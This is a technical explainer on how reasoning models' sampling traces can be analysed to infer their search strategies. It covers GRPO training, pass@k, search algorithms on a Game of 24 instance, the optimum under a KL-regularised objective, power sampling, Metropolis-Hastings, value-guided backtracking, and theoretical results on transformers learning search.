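# Using sampling traces to reverse-engineer the search strategies of reasoning models

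## Reasoning models, their traces and what counts as a search strategy

A reasoning model is a language model that has learned, usually through reinforcement learning, to write a long text before it gives its answer. This text is called the trace, or the chain of thought. On a hard mathematics problem it may run to thousands of words, in which the model tries an approach, drops it, tries another and checks the result. The trace reads much like the log of a search program, which solves puzzles or plays chess by working through options in some order. People write the rule that sets the order in a search program, but nobody wrote the rule, if there is one, that determines what a reasoning model tries next. Researchers have to infer it from the trace, from what happens when they interfere with the writing, and from measurements inside the network.

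### From base model to reasoning model

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. The network takes in the question $q$ and everything written so far and gives a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A program draws one token from that distribution, appends it and runs the network again. The probability of a whole output is therefore a product:

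$$p(x_1,\dots,x_T \mid q)=\prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t \mid q, x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Because tokens are drawn at random, the same question gives different traces on different runs. The model cannot delete a token once it is drawn. To backtrack, it has to write that a line is bad and then resume from an earlier step in its reasoning, so all backtracking adds text to the trace.

A base model is a network that has only learned to predict the next token of a large body of text. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes the best-known public recipe for turning one into a reasoning model. DeepSeek-AI trained its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic checker scores the final answer. For mathematics, the checker compares the answer with the known one, and for programming, it runs the code against tests. The model also received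 a reward for putting its reasoning between the required markers, but neither reward depended on how it reasoned.

The learning rule was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each question the model writes a group of attempts, 16 in this case, and each attempt $i$ with reward $r_i$ gets a score relative to its group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

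Suppose four of the 16 attempts are right and get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0 (leaving the format reward aside). The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update makes the right attempts more probable and the wrong ones less probable, within limits that keep the model from changing too much at once. The score applies to the whole attempt, so a useless detour in a successful trace is reinforced as much as the step that solved the problem. This is one reason not to assume that everything in a trained model's trace is there because it helps.

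With no other training, DeepSeek-R1-Zero went from 15.6% to 77.9% on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Its traces grew longer throughout training, and at one stage it suddenly began using the word "wait" more often when reconsidering a step. DeepSeek trained the released model, DeepSeek-R1, on thousands of examples of conversational, human-like thinking before its reinforcement learning, so some of the style of its traces came from those examples rather than from the reward.

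The 77.9% is a pass@1 score, the success rate of a single attempt. More generally, pass@k is the share of problems that at least one of $k$ sampled attempts solves. If one attempt at a problem succeeds with probability $p$, then $k$ attempts succeed with probability $1-(1-p)^k$. Putting a measured success rate into that formula gives results that are too low on average, as *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) showed. The standard estimate instead takes $n$ attempts of which $c$ were right, and works out the chance that $k$ of them picked without replacement would all be failures:

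$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

With 4 right out of 16, this puts pass@4 at 0.73.

The measure distinguishes whether a model can find an answer at all from whether it can find one in few attempts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared models before and after RLVR and found that the trained models did better at small $k$ but the base models did better at large $k$. This suggests that the training mostly increases the probability of outputs the base model could already produce. The finding is disputed. The survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, discusses it alongside work in which trained models produced solutions absent from the base model. The idea that training reweights the base model's existing outputs has an exact counterpart in the power distribution,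 which is the base model's distribution over whole outputs with each probability raised to a power above 1 and renormalised.

### Search on a small puzzle

In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers by addition, subtraction, multiplication or division, using each number once, to make 24. *ReJump* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) includes the instance 3, 11, 11 and 12, which can be solved with (3 − 11/11) × 12.

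In search terms, a state is a partial solution, here the numbers left to use, and the starting state is {3, 11, 11, 12}. An action replaces two of the numbers with the result of one operation on them, so 11/11 leads to {1, 3, 12}. The goal is a single number, 24, and every complete attempt takes three actions. The states form a search tree, in which each state is linked to the one it extends. There are 22 different first actions.

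A value function estimates how likely a state is to lead to success. This puzzle is small enough to check every completion of a state. Adding the elevens gives {3, 12, 22}, which has 108 possible completions (three pairs, six results for each, then six ways to combine the last two numbers), and none of them makes 24. Dividing the elevens gives {1, 3, 12}, and exactly one of its 108 completions makes 24. A solver doesn't know this in advance and has to estimate it, and search methods differ largely in how they use the estimate.

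- **Depth-first search** follows one line to its end, then returns to the most recent state with untried actions. If it begins with 11 + 11, it grinds through all 108 completions of {3, 12, 22} before it gets back to the four original numbers, unless some estimate tells it to give up sooner.
- **Breadth-first search** looks at all 22 states one move away, then everything two moves away, then everything three moves away. It cannot finish early on this puzzle, since every solution lies at the third level.
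- **Best-first search** always extends the most promising state it knows of, wherever in the tree that state lies. Given a good value function it goes to {1, 3, 12} at once. A\* is the classic version: it extends the state with the lowest $f(n)=g(n)+h(n)$, the cost so far plus the estimated cost remaining.
- **Monte Carlo tree search** gets its estimates by sampling. It picks a state, favouring those with good results so far but also those it has seldom visited, adds a new state below it, plays on to the end, and credits the outcome to every state along the path. Purely random play from {1, 3, 12} succeeds once in 108 tries, so for a long time the good state would look no better than the dead one. Systems that apply the method to language models often let the model's own probabilities steer the choice, as Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *When LLM Meets Tree Search*.

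Any of these can run with a language model inside. In Tree of Thoughts, a method from 2023, the model proposes next steps and evaluates the resulting states, while a control program outside the model stores the tree and chooses which state to explore next. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this arrangement in detail. In the depth-first version, the model rates each state as sure, maybe or impossible, and the program backtracks as soon as a state is rated impossible. The breadth-first version keeps only the few most promising states at each level. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the breadth-first version solved 74% of Game of 24 problems with GPT-4, against 4% when the model only reasoned step by step. Nobody needs to reverse-engineer the search strategy here, because it is written in the control program.

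A reasoning model has no such program around it. It produces one long sample, so any search has to take place in that text or in the network. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), which proposes that models can learn to perform search in context, observes that stopping a line that is going nowhere and returning to an earlier state that looks promising are enough to build any tree search. A model can do both by writing a sentence, so the text is a sufficient medium for search. The benefit of searching is mainly efficiency. In principle, many independent attempts would find the same answers, but on the Game of 24 tree search needed only about a quarter of the effort.

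Knowing when to abandon a line of reasoning is harder. An explicit search program can consult a reward or a judge while it runs. Wei and colleagues stress that RLVR is different, because its reward changes the network's weights during training and is not available when the model works on a new problem. So when a reasoning model writes that it should go back, the decision depends on the network's own estimate of whether the line is worth continuing.

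Here is a trace for the puzzle, invented for illustration, with labels in brackets:

> Add the elevens, 11 + 11 = 22. Then 22 − 12 = 10 and 10 × 3 = 30. Too big. *[calculation]* That start doesn't seem to help, so back to the four numbers. *[backtrack]* Divide the elevens instead: 11/11 = 1, then 3 − 1 = 2, and 2 × 12 = 24. *[calculation]* Check: 3, 11, 11 and 12 each appear once, and (3 − 11/11) × 12 = 2 × 12 = 24. *[check]*

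A search strategy here is a rule that chooses the next state to examine based on what has gone before, and a single short trace fits many such rules. This trace could come from depth-first search with an estimate that led it to abandon 22 after one failure, from best-first search, or from no tree search at all, just two complete attempts in a row with a test after each. That last procedure is rejection sampling, one of the explicit samplers, which are procedures that people have written to draw outputs from a stated target distribution. The trace does rule out plain depth-first search, which would have tried the other 107 completions of {3, 12, 22} before going back to the start. Telling the remaining strategies apart takes many traces, or problems on which they would lead to different next moves.

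Real traces for the same puzzle can differ a good deal even when the final answers are the same. Zeng and colleagues compared three models that all arrived at (3 − 11/11) × 12. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 3 Mini Beta both went straight to this solution, but only Grok checked it. DeepSeek-R1 tried several approaches, including some that began with 11 + 11, and it both backtracked and verified.

### Three claims that often run together

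Saying that reasoning models search can mean that their written reasoning looks like search, that the written search determines the answer, or that the network computes a search internally. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

Researchers can tell whether a trace looks like search by reading it. They mark the partial solutions, link them into a tree, and count how often the trace returns to an earlier one. DeepSeek-R1's trace on the puzzle above plainly looks like search. This method can also show which algorithm the order of visits most resembles, but it cannot show that the order had any effect.

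Testing whether the written search determines the answer requires changing the text and seeing whether the answer changes. In the invented trace, one could delete the sentence that goes back to the four numbers, or generate a hundred new continuations from just before it and a hundred from just after, and compare how many end at 24. If the two counts were similar, the sentence had little effect on whether the model reached 24.

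A coarser intervention is to change how much the model writes. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) did this by having GPT-OSS-120B play a game at medium and at high reasoning effort. The weights were the same, but the high setting produced larger search trees in the traces and more wins. The paper also found that models with larger trees won more often, but this is a correlation, and better models might simply write more. It treats the GPT-OSS-120B result as causal evidence that search effort drives the gain. The result is good evidence that longer deliberation helps, but weaker evidence that branching does, because the effort setting changes everything about the trace at once, including how carefully the model works through each line of play.

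The claim that the network internally computes a search is about activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it processes and generates text. A probe is a small classifier that tries to predict some property from the activations, such as whether the current answer is correct. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to the activations to see whether behaviour changes. The survey by Hu and colleagues includes probes that can predict whether an answer is correct and steering vectors that control reflection. Both results are relevant, but neither shows that the network computes a search. A direction that makes a model write "wait" might affect only the use of that word. Stronger evidence would be activations that already represent 11/11 as an alternative, with some estimate of its worth, while the model is still writing about 11 + 11, and that affect the next move when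 researchers alter them.

Any of the three can hold without the others. A network might settle on (3 − 11/11) × 12 within the first few tokens and then write some false starts because traces with false starts earned reward in training. The text would then look like search, but the written search would not affect the answer. Or each step might be a simple reaction to the text so far, with that text as the only memory. The written search would then determine the answer even though no search took place inside the network. Claude 3.7 Sonnet went straight to the answer. It may have weighed alternatives internally and written down only the winner, or its first guess may have been lucky, and the trace isn't enough to tell which.

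Knowing which algorithm generated a model's training traces does not show that the model runs that algorithm internally. *ChainSearch* (2026) describes a model trained on traces that its developers generated with a modified A\* on Countdown puzzles, which are like the Game of 24 but with a varying target. The developers state that they do not assume the trained model runs A\* internally or explicitly stores alternative search states. They are right to be cautious, because the training only rewarded predicting the next token of those traces, and a network can learn to do that well without computing $f(n)$ for any state.

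### What outsiders can see of a trace

All of this work needs access to traces, which the companies with the strongest models mostly don't give. Anthropic's developer documentation, *Thinking*, covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 and states that no setting returns the raw chain of thought. Developers can get a summary written by a different model, but on the newest models they must request it. OpenAI also withholds the raw reasoning of its models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, and offers summaries on request. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes the same practice for the Gemini 2.5 and 3 series.

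Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking, and summaries began with the Claude 4 models, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*. This is why the comparison on 3, 11, 11, 12 could include a closed model.

A summary is a poor basis for reconstructing a search. Even if it keeps the key ideas, it may well drop a branch the model abandoned after ten words, or merge three visits to the same state into one, and those details distinguish one search rule from another. Developers can still learn how many tokens the model used, because they pay for them. Bai, Ma and colleagues (2026) had to use summaries for closed models in *TsuGO*, a study of how models search in Go problems. They treat the summaries as observable artifacts rather than as the complete computation, and they warn that length measures from summaries are not comparable with those from full traces.

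Interventions are harder still. To test whether a sentence matters, researchers must edit the trace and let the model continue from there. Anthropic's interface requires developers to pass reasoning back unchanged, and it ignores any text they insert into a hidden block. From GPT-6.2 on, OpenAI's interface discards reasoning if someone has edited the conversation before it. OpenAI describes this and several other rules as safeguards against distillation, the training of other models on its models' outputs. Outsiders also can't measure activations without the weights.

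Most studies therefore use open-weight models such as DeepSeek-R1, the Qwen family and GPT-OSS, whose developers publish the trained network. The trace is ordinary text that anyone running the model can read, cut or rewrite. The blog post *what is reasoning* illustrates how GPT-OSS places its trace between special markers before the final answer.

Findings from models with visible traces may not apply to other models. In Bai and colleagues' easiest setting, where the model picks a first move from four options, the best open model, Kimi-K2.5, was right 52% of the time, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose full traces they could not see, was right 80% of the time. Stronger models may also search differently. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* suggests that larger models can carry out more of the search process in their activations without writing it down. If so, a model of late 2026 might solve 3,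 11, 11, 12 in one line where DeepSeek-R1 needed several attempts, and we could not tell from its trace whether it had stopped searching or was searching inside the network.

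## Theory: what explicit samplers compute and what reinforcement learning should produce

We could calculate how often a reasoning model should write each trace if training reached the optimum of its objective, or if the model sampled its outputs from some other known distribution. These candidate distributions lead to different predictions about traces, and some of the predictions already fail. Below, $y$ is a whole output (trace and answer together), and $p(y)$ is the probability that the base model writes $y$ in response to a fixed question.

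### The optimum under a right-or-wrong reward

The usual objective rewards success and penalizes moving away from the base model $p$. The penalty is the KL divergence, the average of $\log(\pi(y)/p(y))$ over outputs $y$ of the trained model $\pi$. It is zero only when the two models agree.

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{p(y)}$$

The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for drift. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) finds the maximum in the standard way, by adding a multiplier $\lambda$ for the constraint that probabilities sum to 1 and then setting the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y)$ to zero.

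$$r(y)-\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{p(y)}+1\right)+\lambda=0$$

Apart from the reward and the logarithm, every term here is the same for all outputs. So $\log\pi(y)$ equals $\log p(y)+r(y)/\beta$ plus a constant, which gives

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{p(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_{y'}p(y')\,e^{r(y')/\beta}$$

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) rewrites the objective as $J(\pi)=\beta\,[\log Z-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)]$, so $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum, and any other model scores lower than $\pi^*$ by $\beta$ times its KL divergence from it.

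If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the optimum multiplies the base model's probability of each correct output by $e^{1/\beta}/Z$ and of each wrong one by $1/Z$. If the base model is right 10% of the time, a $\beta$ of 0.23 makes the optimum right 90% of the time. As $\beta$ shrinks towards zero, the optimum approaches the base model restricted to its correct outputs, which Dymetman calls the filtered model. Rejection sampling from the base model, with the checker as the test, draws from this same distribution.

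The relative odds of two correct outputs never change. If the base model writes one correct solution three times as often as another, so does the ideal trained model. This makes a prediction about anything one might count in a trace. Let $f$ be a feature such as "backtracks at least once". Its frequency in the filtered model is its frequency among the base model's correct outputs, and by Bayes' rule that is

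$$P_{\text{filtered}}(f)=P_{\text{base}}(f)\times\frac{P_{\text{base}}(\text{correct}\mid f)}{P_{\text{base}}(\text{correct})}$$

So if base-model traces that backtrack succeed twice as often as the average trace, training should double the share of traces that backtrack. A habit unrelated to success should stay as common as before. A habit that correlates with success without causing it should spread just as a useful one would.

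The optimum also implies that pass@k should rise for every $k$ on every question the base model can sometimes solve, because every correct output gains probability and a single attempt becomes more likely to succeed. But in the comparisons described earlier, base models overtook their trained versions at large $k$. Either real training does not reach this optimum, or it gets close on the training questions and the gain does not carry over to new ones.

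There are good reasons to suspect that reinforcement learning reduces the variety of a model's correct outputs. Some training recipes drop the KL term, and a model that always writes the same correct solution then scores as well as one that keeps all the variety. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) analyses planning problems and finds that without the KL term, diversity keeps falling as training goes on. Keeping the term preserves some diversity but lowers training accuracy. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) cites an analysis in which training with the KL term still amplified whatever imbalance the base model had among its correct outputs.

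Dymetman's explanation is that a real network may be unable to represent the filtered model, and with a small $\beta$ the objective then favours whichever representable distribution is right most often, which tends to be a narrow one. Dymetman's toy case has 27 three-token sequences, and a sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match. The model's last token can depend only on the middle one. At $1/\beta=5$ the trained model put 97% of its probability on the three sequences whose tokens are all the same, and at $1/\beta=10$ it put 97% on just one. The filtered model spreads its probability over all nine correct sequences. Dymetman notes that for large networks this is a qualitative prediction, not a theorem. The prediction does match what people see.

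### The power distribution

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, reason that if reinforcement learning mostly sharpens the base model, one could sharpen it directly, with no training and no checker. Their target is the power distribution:

$$\pi_\alpha(y)=\frac{p(y)^\alpha}{\sum_{y'}p(y')^\alpha},\qquad \alpha>1$$

The power distribution is related to the optimum above. In *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, Tomihari and Sato (2026) replace the reward with the model's own log-probability. The formula then gives $p(y)\,e^{\log p(y)/\beta}=p(y)^{1+1/\beta}$, so a power of 4 corresponds to a $\beta$ of one third. Because the formula has no term for correctness, the power distribution favours any output to which the base model already assigns high probability, including mistakes.

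Suppose a base model has only three possible outputs for some question: correct solution A with probability 0.30, correct solution B with 0.10, and a wrong answer C with 0.60.

| Target | A (correct) | B (correct) | C (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, β = 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, β near 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Power 4, no reward | 0.06 | 0.001 | 0.94 |
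| Power 4 and reward, β near 0 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 |

With the reward alone, A stays three times as likely as B. With power 4 alone, the ratio becomes 81 to 1, and the wrong answer gets nearly all the probability. The last row combines the two. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) treats all of these as cases of one KL-regularised objective with different rewards, $\beta$ and reference models. The combined target would give a high success rate with little variety among the successes, which is what the pass@k comparisons suggest.

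A higher power helps on a given question when the correct outputs are also the likely ones. The derivative of accuracy with respect to $\alpha$ is the covariance, under $\pi_\alpha$, between correctness and $\log p(y)$. Tomihari and Sato express the accuracy gain using the same kind of covariance. In the table, this covariance is negative.

Trace length also helps separate the candidates. Each extra token multiplies an output's probability by a number below 1, so long outputs tend to be unlikely, and the exact power distribution should tend to favour short ones. A right-or-wrong reward can explain why DeepSeek-R1-Zero's traces grew longer if the base model's longer attempts succeeded more often, but it is hard to see how sharpening alone could explain that growth.

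### Why low temperature is something else

Low-temperature sampling also raises probabilities to a power, but one token at a time. At temperature $1/\alpha$, it raises the next-token probabilities at each position to the power $\alpha$, renormalises them and draws a token. This does not sample from the power distribution, although people often assume it does. An example with two-token outputs is enough to show the difference.

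Let $p(ab)=0.44$, $p(ba)=0.28$ and $p(bb)=0.28$, with a power of 2. The base model starts with $a$ 44% of the time. Under the power distribution, the weight of a first token is the sum of the squares of the outputs that begin with it:

$$a:\ 0.44^2=0.1936\qquad b:\ 0.28^2+0.28^2=0.1568$$

So $a$ comes first about 55% of the time. Low temperature squares the sum instead:

$$a:\ 0.44^2=0.1936\qquad b:\ (0.28+0.28)^2=0.3136$$

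Now $a$ comes first only about 38% of the time, so one method makes $a$ more common and the other makes it rarer. Low temperature favors $b$ because it is the likelier token, and cannot account for the probability behind $b$ being split between two endings.

Tomihari and Sato give the exact size of the gap for any two tokens. It depends on the Rényi entropy of what follows each one, $H_\alpha=\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\log\sum_z p(z)^\alpha$, which measures how widely the possible continuations spread. The odds of $a$ over $b$ under the power distribution equal the low-temperature odds times

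$$\exp\big((1-\alpha)(H_\alpha(\text{after }a)-H_\alpha(\text{after }b))\big)$$

In the example, the entropy is 0 after $a$ and $\log 2$ after $b$, so the factor is 2, which matches the ratio of the odds, 1.23 to 0.62.

Karan and Du interpret this as an implicit form of planning, since the choice of a token depends on the text that could follow it. That is fair, but the planning favours predictable text. A phrase such as "let me try something else" presumably leaves many continuations open, which would lower its probability under the power distribution.

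### Metropolis-Hastings, step by step

Nobody can draw from the power distribution directly, because the sum in its denominator runs over every possible output. Metropolis-Hastings, a general method from the 1950s, gets around this because it only ever compares two outputs, and the denominator cancels. Applied to text, it starts from a complete output $x$ and repeats four steps:

1. Cut the text at a random position and keep what comes before.
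2. Resample everything after the cut, which gives a candidate $x'$.
3. Compute the acceptance probability $A$.
4. Accept the candidate with probability $A$. Otherwise delete it and keep $x$.

With $q(x'\mid x)$ as the probability of proposing $x'$ from $x$, the acceptance probability is

$$A=\min\left(1,\ \frac{p(x')^\alpha\,q(x\mid x')}{p(x)^\alpha\,q(x'\mid x)}\right)$$

The second factor corrects for the fact that the proposal already favours some texts over others. Suppose the base model itself does the resampling and the two texts have equal length, so that every cut is equally likely in both. The part before the cut cancels. Write $s$ for the probability of the old suffix given what comes before it, and $s'$ for the new one. The proposal makes $s'$ with probability $s'$ and would make $s$ with probability $s$, so

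$$A=\min\left(1,\ \left(\frac{s'}{s}\right)^{\alpha}\cdot\frac{s}{s'}\right)=\min\left(1,\ \left(\frac{s'}{s}\right)^{\alpha-1}\right)$$

The sampler always accepts a suffix that is more likely than the old one. At power 4, it accepts a suffix half as likely as the old one with probability $(1/2)^3$, or 1/8.

The two-token example shows why the sampler settles on the target distribution. The power is again 2, and the cut is at the start. In the target, $ab$ has weight 0.1936. From $ab$, the base model proposes $ba$ with probability 0.28, and the sampler accepts with probability 0.28/0.44, so the flow from $ab$ to $ba$ is about 0.0345. In the other direction, $ba$ has weight 0.0784, the base model proposes $ab$ with probability 0.44, and the sampler always accepts, so the flow is also about 0.0345. The flows balance in this way between every pair of outputs, so a sampler that has reached the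 target proportions stays there.

Karan and Du changed two things for practical use. They build the text in blocks of 192 tokens and run about ten rounds of cutting and resampling after each block, which comes to roughly nine times the tokens of ordinary generation. On mathematics this brought base models close to the accuracy of reinforcement learning. They also resample with the base model at temperature $1/\alpha$ instead of the plain base model, so the simple rule with exponent $\alpha-1$ no longer applies. The likelihoods then cancel altogether, and what remains is

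$$A=\min\left(1,\ \prod_t\frac{\sum_v p(v\mid x'_{<t})^\alpha}{\sum_v p(v\mid x_{<t})^\alpha}\right)$$

where $t$ runs over the positions after the cut and $v$ over the vocabulary. Each sum is large when the next-token distribution is concentrated. In this version the sampler prefers a suffix along which the model was confident at every step, which will often, though not always, be the more likely suffix.

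The guarantee holds only in the limit of many steps, and ten per block is far from that limit. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, ran 400-step chains and found that at higher powers the chains got stuck at likely texts. The likelihoods of whole blocks often differ by factors of $e^{20}$ or more. Under the simple rule, a suffix $e^{20}$ times less likely gets accepted with probability $e^{-10}$ at power 1.5 and $e^{-60}$ at power 4. Both probabilities are so small that acceptance depends almost entirely on which suffix is more likely, and hardly on the exact power. Talwar and colleagues conclude that the method works as hill-climbing on likelihood. So even if a reasoning model behaves like a practical power sampler, that does not show that it targets the power distribution.

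### Stepping back when the value function is wrong

Metropolis-Hastings needs a finished text before it can reject anything. A value function allows earlier decisions. For a right-or-wrong reward, let $V(y_{1:h})$ be the probability that the base model, continuing from the first $h$ steps, ends up correct. With exact values one can draw from the filtered model in a single pass, by choosing each step with probability proportional to

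$$p(y_h\mid y_{1:h-1})\;V(y_{1:h})$$

If training reached the filtered optimum, the model would adjust the base model's probability for each token according to how that token changed the base model's chance of success. The ratio of its token probabilities to the base model's would be a value function, whether or not any part of the network represented one.

Real value functions are estimates, and *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty et al., 2025) shows how small errors in them add up. In one example, the base model writes strings of $a$, $b$ and $c$ uniformly at random, and a string is correct if it contains no $c$. The estimate is perfect except that it overrates any partial string ending in $a$ by a factor of $1+\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, single-pass sampling picks $a$ at each step with probability 1.1/2.1, about 52.4%, instead of 50%. It never corrects this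 error, so the excess of $a$'s grows with the length of the string. Over 100 steps, it produces an average of 52 $a$'s instead of 50, well within the standard deviation of 5. Over 10,000 steps, it produces an average of 5,238 instead of 5,000, with a standard deviation of 50, so it hardly ever produces a typical correct string.

Their remedy, VGB, is a random walk on the search tree that can go up as well as down. From the current state $y_{1:h}$, the options have these weights:

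- back to the parent: $\hat V(y_{1:h})$
- on to a child: $p(y_{h+1}\mid y_{1:h})\,\hat V(y_{1:h+1})$

At each step, the walk has a 50% chance of staying put, for technical reasons. Otherwise it goes back or moves to a child, with probabilities proportional to the weights. For example, the state {3, 12, 22} from the earlier Game of 24 puzzle is a dead end. Suppose the estimate wrongly gives it a 2% chance of success, while the weights of its children add up to only 0.1%. The overestimate made the walk more likely to enter this state, but it is also the weight for going back, so when the walk next moves, it goes back with probability 0.02/0.021, or about 95%.

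More generally, each link between a state and its parent has weight $p(y_{1:h})\hat V(y_{1:h})$. The walk chooses among the links at its current state in proportion to their weights, so in the long run it visits each state in proportion to the total weight of that state's links. A complete output has only one link. If the checker supplies the final value, that link's weight is $p(y)r(y)$, exactly as the filtered model requires. Errors in $\hat V$ at intermediate states change how long the walk takes but don't bias which complete outputs it ends up at.

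The guarantee assumes that every estimate is within a factor $1+\varepsilon$ of the truth and that the exact checker is available at the end. The number of moves in one run then grows roughly with the square of the length $H$. A run may stop at an incomplete output, so getting a finished one takes on the order of $H^3$ moves. This is still far faster than rejecting whole outputs, which can take exponentially long. If the estimates are only good on average and there is no exact checker, the bound grows to around $H^5$, and the guarantee is only that typical correct outputs do not become too rare. A reasoning model working on a new problem has, at best, estimates that are good on average and no exact checker.

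VGB also backtracks far more than any reasoning model. When the values are exact, the weights of the children add up to the value of the current state, so half of the walk's moves go back even when nothing is wrong. The argument about compounding errors applies most directly to a separate value function added to a language model. Rohatgi and colleagues note that errors do not compound this way if the estimates are consistent, meaning they are the exact values for some slightly different reward. The values implied by a trained model's own token probabilities always have that property, so the theory does not show that a reasoning model must backtrack to control small errors.

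A solver that needs only one correct answer can backtrack much less than one that must sample answers in the right proportions. *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (Azarmehr, Behnezhad and Ghafari, 2026) considers an algorithm that can resume generation from any state it has seen and aims to reach a target in the fewest steps. Suppose success takes $n$ good steps in a row, and each step has an even chance of falling into a dead end. Independent attempts succeed once in $2^n$ tries on average, while an algorithm that retries each failed step needs about $2n$ steps in total. The paper's main theorem is that, if the algorithm knows the exact expected number of steps remaining from each state, the best strategy keeps only one state at a time. It generates a successor, moves there if the expected number of remaining steps is lower, and otherwise discards the successor and tries again, so it never goes back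 more than one step.

So when a solver returns from far down a line, this suggests that its estimates were poor when it entered that line, or that it had none. With exact values, the solver in the invented Game of 24 trace would have dropped {3, 12, 22} immediately instead of taking two more steps from it. The kind of error in the estimates matters too. Azarmehr and colleagues get an efficient algorithm when the errors are random and independent, but show that even small errors can defeat any efficient algorithm if an adversary chooses them.

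### Whether training can install a search procedure

None of this says that gradient descent would find a search procedure. Several papers prove that it can, in settings simple enough to analyse.

*Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (Wei and Kim, 2026) compares reinforcement learning with imitation of ideal solutions. The task is to reach a target in a graph that forks into $W$ branches. Each branch is a chain of $K$ links, each link consists of $L$ parallel edges, and the target lies at the end of one branch. The model is a table of probabilities for the next edge given the current one, and before training it moves at random.

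Imitating shortest paths teaches the model to keep going forward. Those paths never contain a backward step, so the probabilities for retreating don't change. When the model is backing out of a wrong branch, each link has $L$ edges that lead back in and only one that leads out. Escaping a branch of $K$ links takes time proportional to $L^K$, and finding the target among $W$ branches takes about $WL^K$ steps. Reinforcement learning lets the model run into dead ends. With a reward for reaching the target and a penalty for length, the model learns to continue retreating once it has started, and the search takes only about $WK$ steps. In a simulation with 15 branches, 15 links and 5 parallel edges, the search time settled at 900 steps, whereas $5^{15}$ is about 30 billion.

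The exponential gap holds in this theoretical model, but the model makes backtracking easy. At the end of a wrong branch the only available move is back, so the network learns to complete a retreat without learning to detect failure and begin one. The length penalty also matters, because without it or a time limit, a random walk eventually reaches the target and earns full reward. The result seems to depend more on the data than on the learning rule, since Wei and Kim also prove that imitation works just as well when the examples are the reinforcement-learned model's own traces, including dead ends.

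Recognising failure does play a part in *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), where an agent explores a hidden tree one node at a time and gets a reward only at a goal leaf. The paper shows that a small transformer with two attention heads, the components that look back over earlier text, can learn randomised depth-first search from this reward alone. One head finds the branches the agent has already tried at the current node and suppresses them. The other detects a failed leaf and triggers the move back up the tree. The mechanism is learned on trees of depth 1 and then depth 2, and also works on deeper trees. When some branches are more likely to hold the goal and later rewards count for less, the agent learns to try the likelier branches first.

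This is the closest of these results to reverse-engineering because it shows what each component does, but it relies on a good deal of help. Yang and colleagues fix most of the attention weights at zero, choose the order of training, and end the episode whenever the agent repeats a move. The environment also labels each failed leaf, and mathematics problems do not come with such labels.

*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) proves that a two-layer transformer can represent depth-first search on a graph of $N$ nodes with a size (heads times width times numerical precision) that grows roughly as $N\log N$, while a single layer needs on the order of $N^2$. It also proves that a two-layer model can learn the procedure, though from carefully chosen depth-first traces rather than from reward. With $k \geq 3$ layers, a transformer can check whether the target lies within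 $1+2^{k-3}$ steps before it writes anything, which is 129 steps for ten layers. It is therefore quite plausible that a deep network could do a substantial part of a search without leaving any of it in the trace, at least when the whole graph is in the prompt.

*Transformers in the Dark* (Kim, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) constructs transformers that carry out several search strategies on trees they can't see in advance, from picking an unexplored state at random to a method related to Monte Carlo tree search. The constructions use an idealised attention that selects single positions, and they allow arbitrary functions at each token. The paper also tests the language model Qwen3-8B on binary trees of depth 6 with eight goals. The model did about as well as picking unexplored states at random, and its thinking mode did worse. Fine-tuning on search trajectories improved it considerably. A trained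 model may therefore not have learned a search algorithm, even if its architecture can express and learn it.

### How far a written "wait" resembles a rejection

When a reasoning model writes "wait, that can't be right" and returns to an earlier step, the process looks a lot like Metropolis-Hastings. The model goes back to some point, writes a new continuation from there, and continues with either the new line or the old one. In one respect the process more closely resembles VGB, because the decision to step back comes before any alternative exists, whereas Metropolis-Hastings writes the alternative first and then compares the two.

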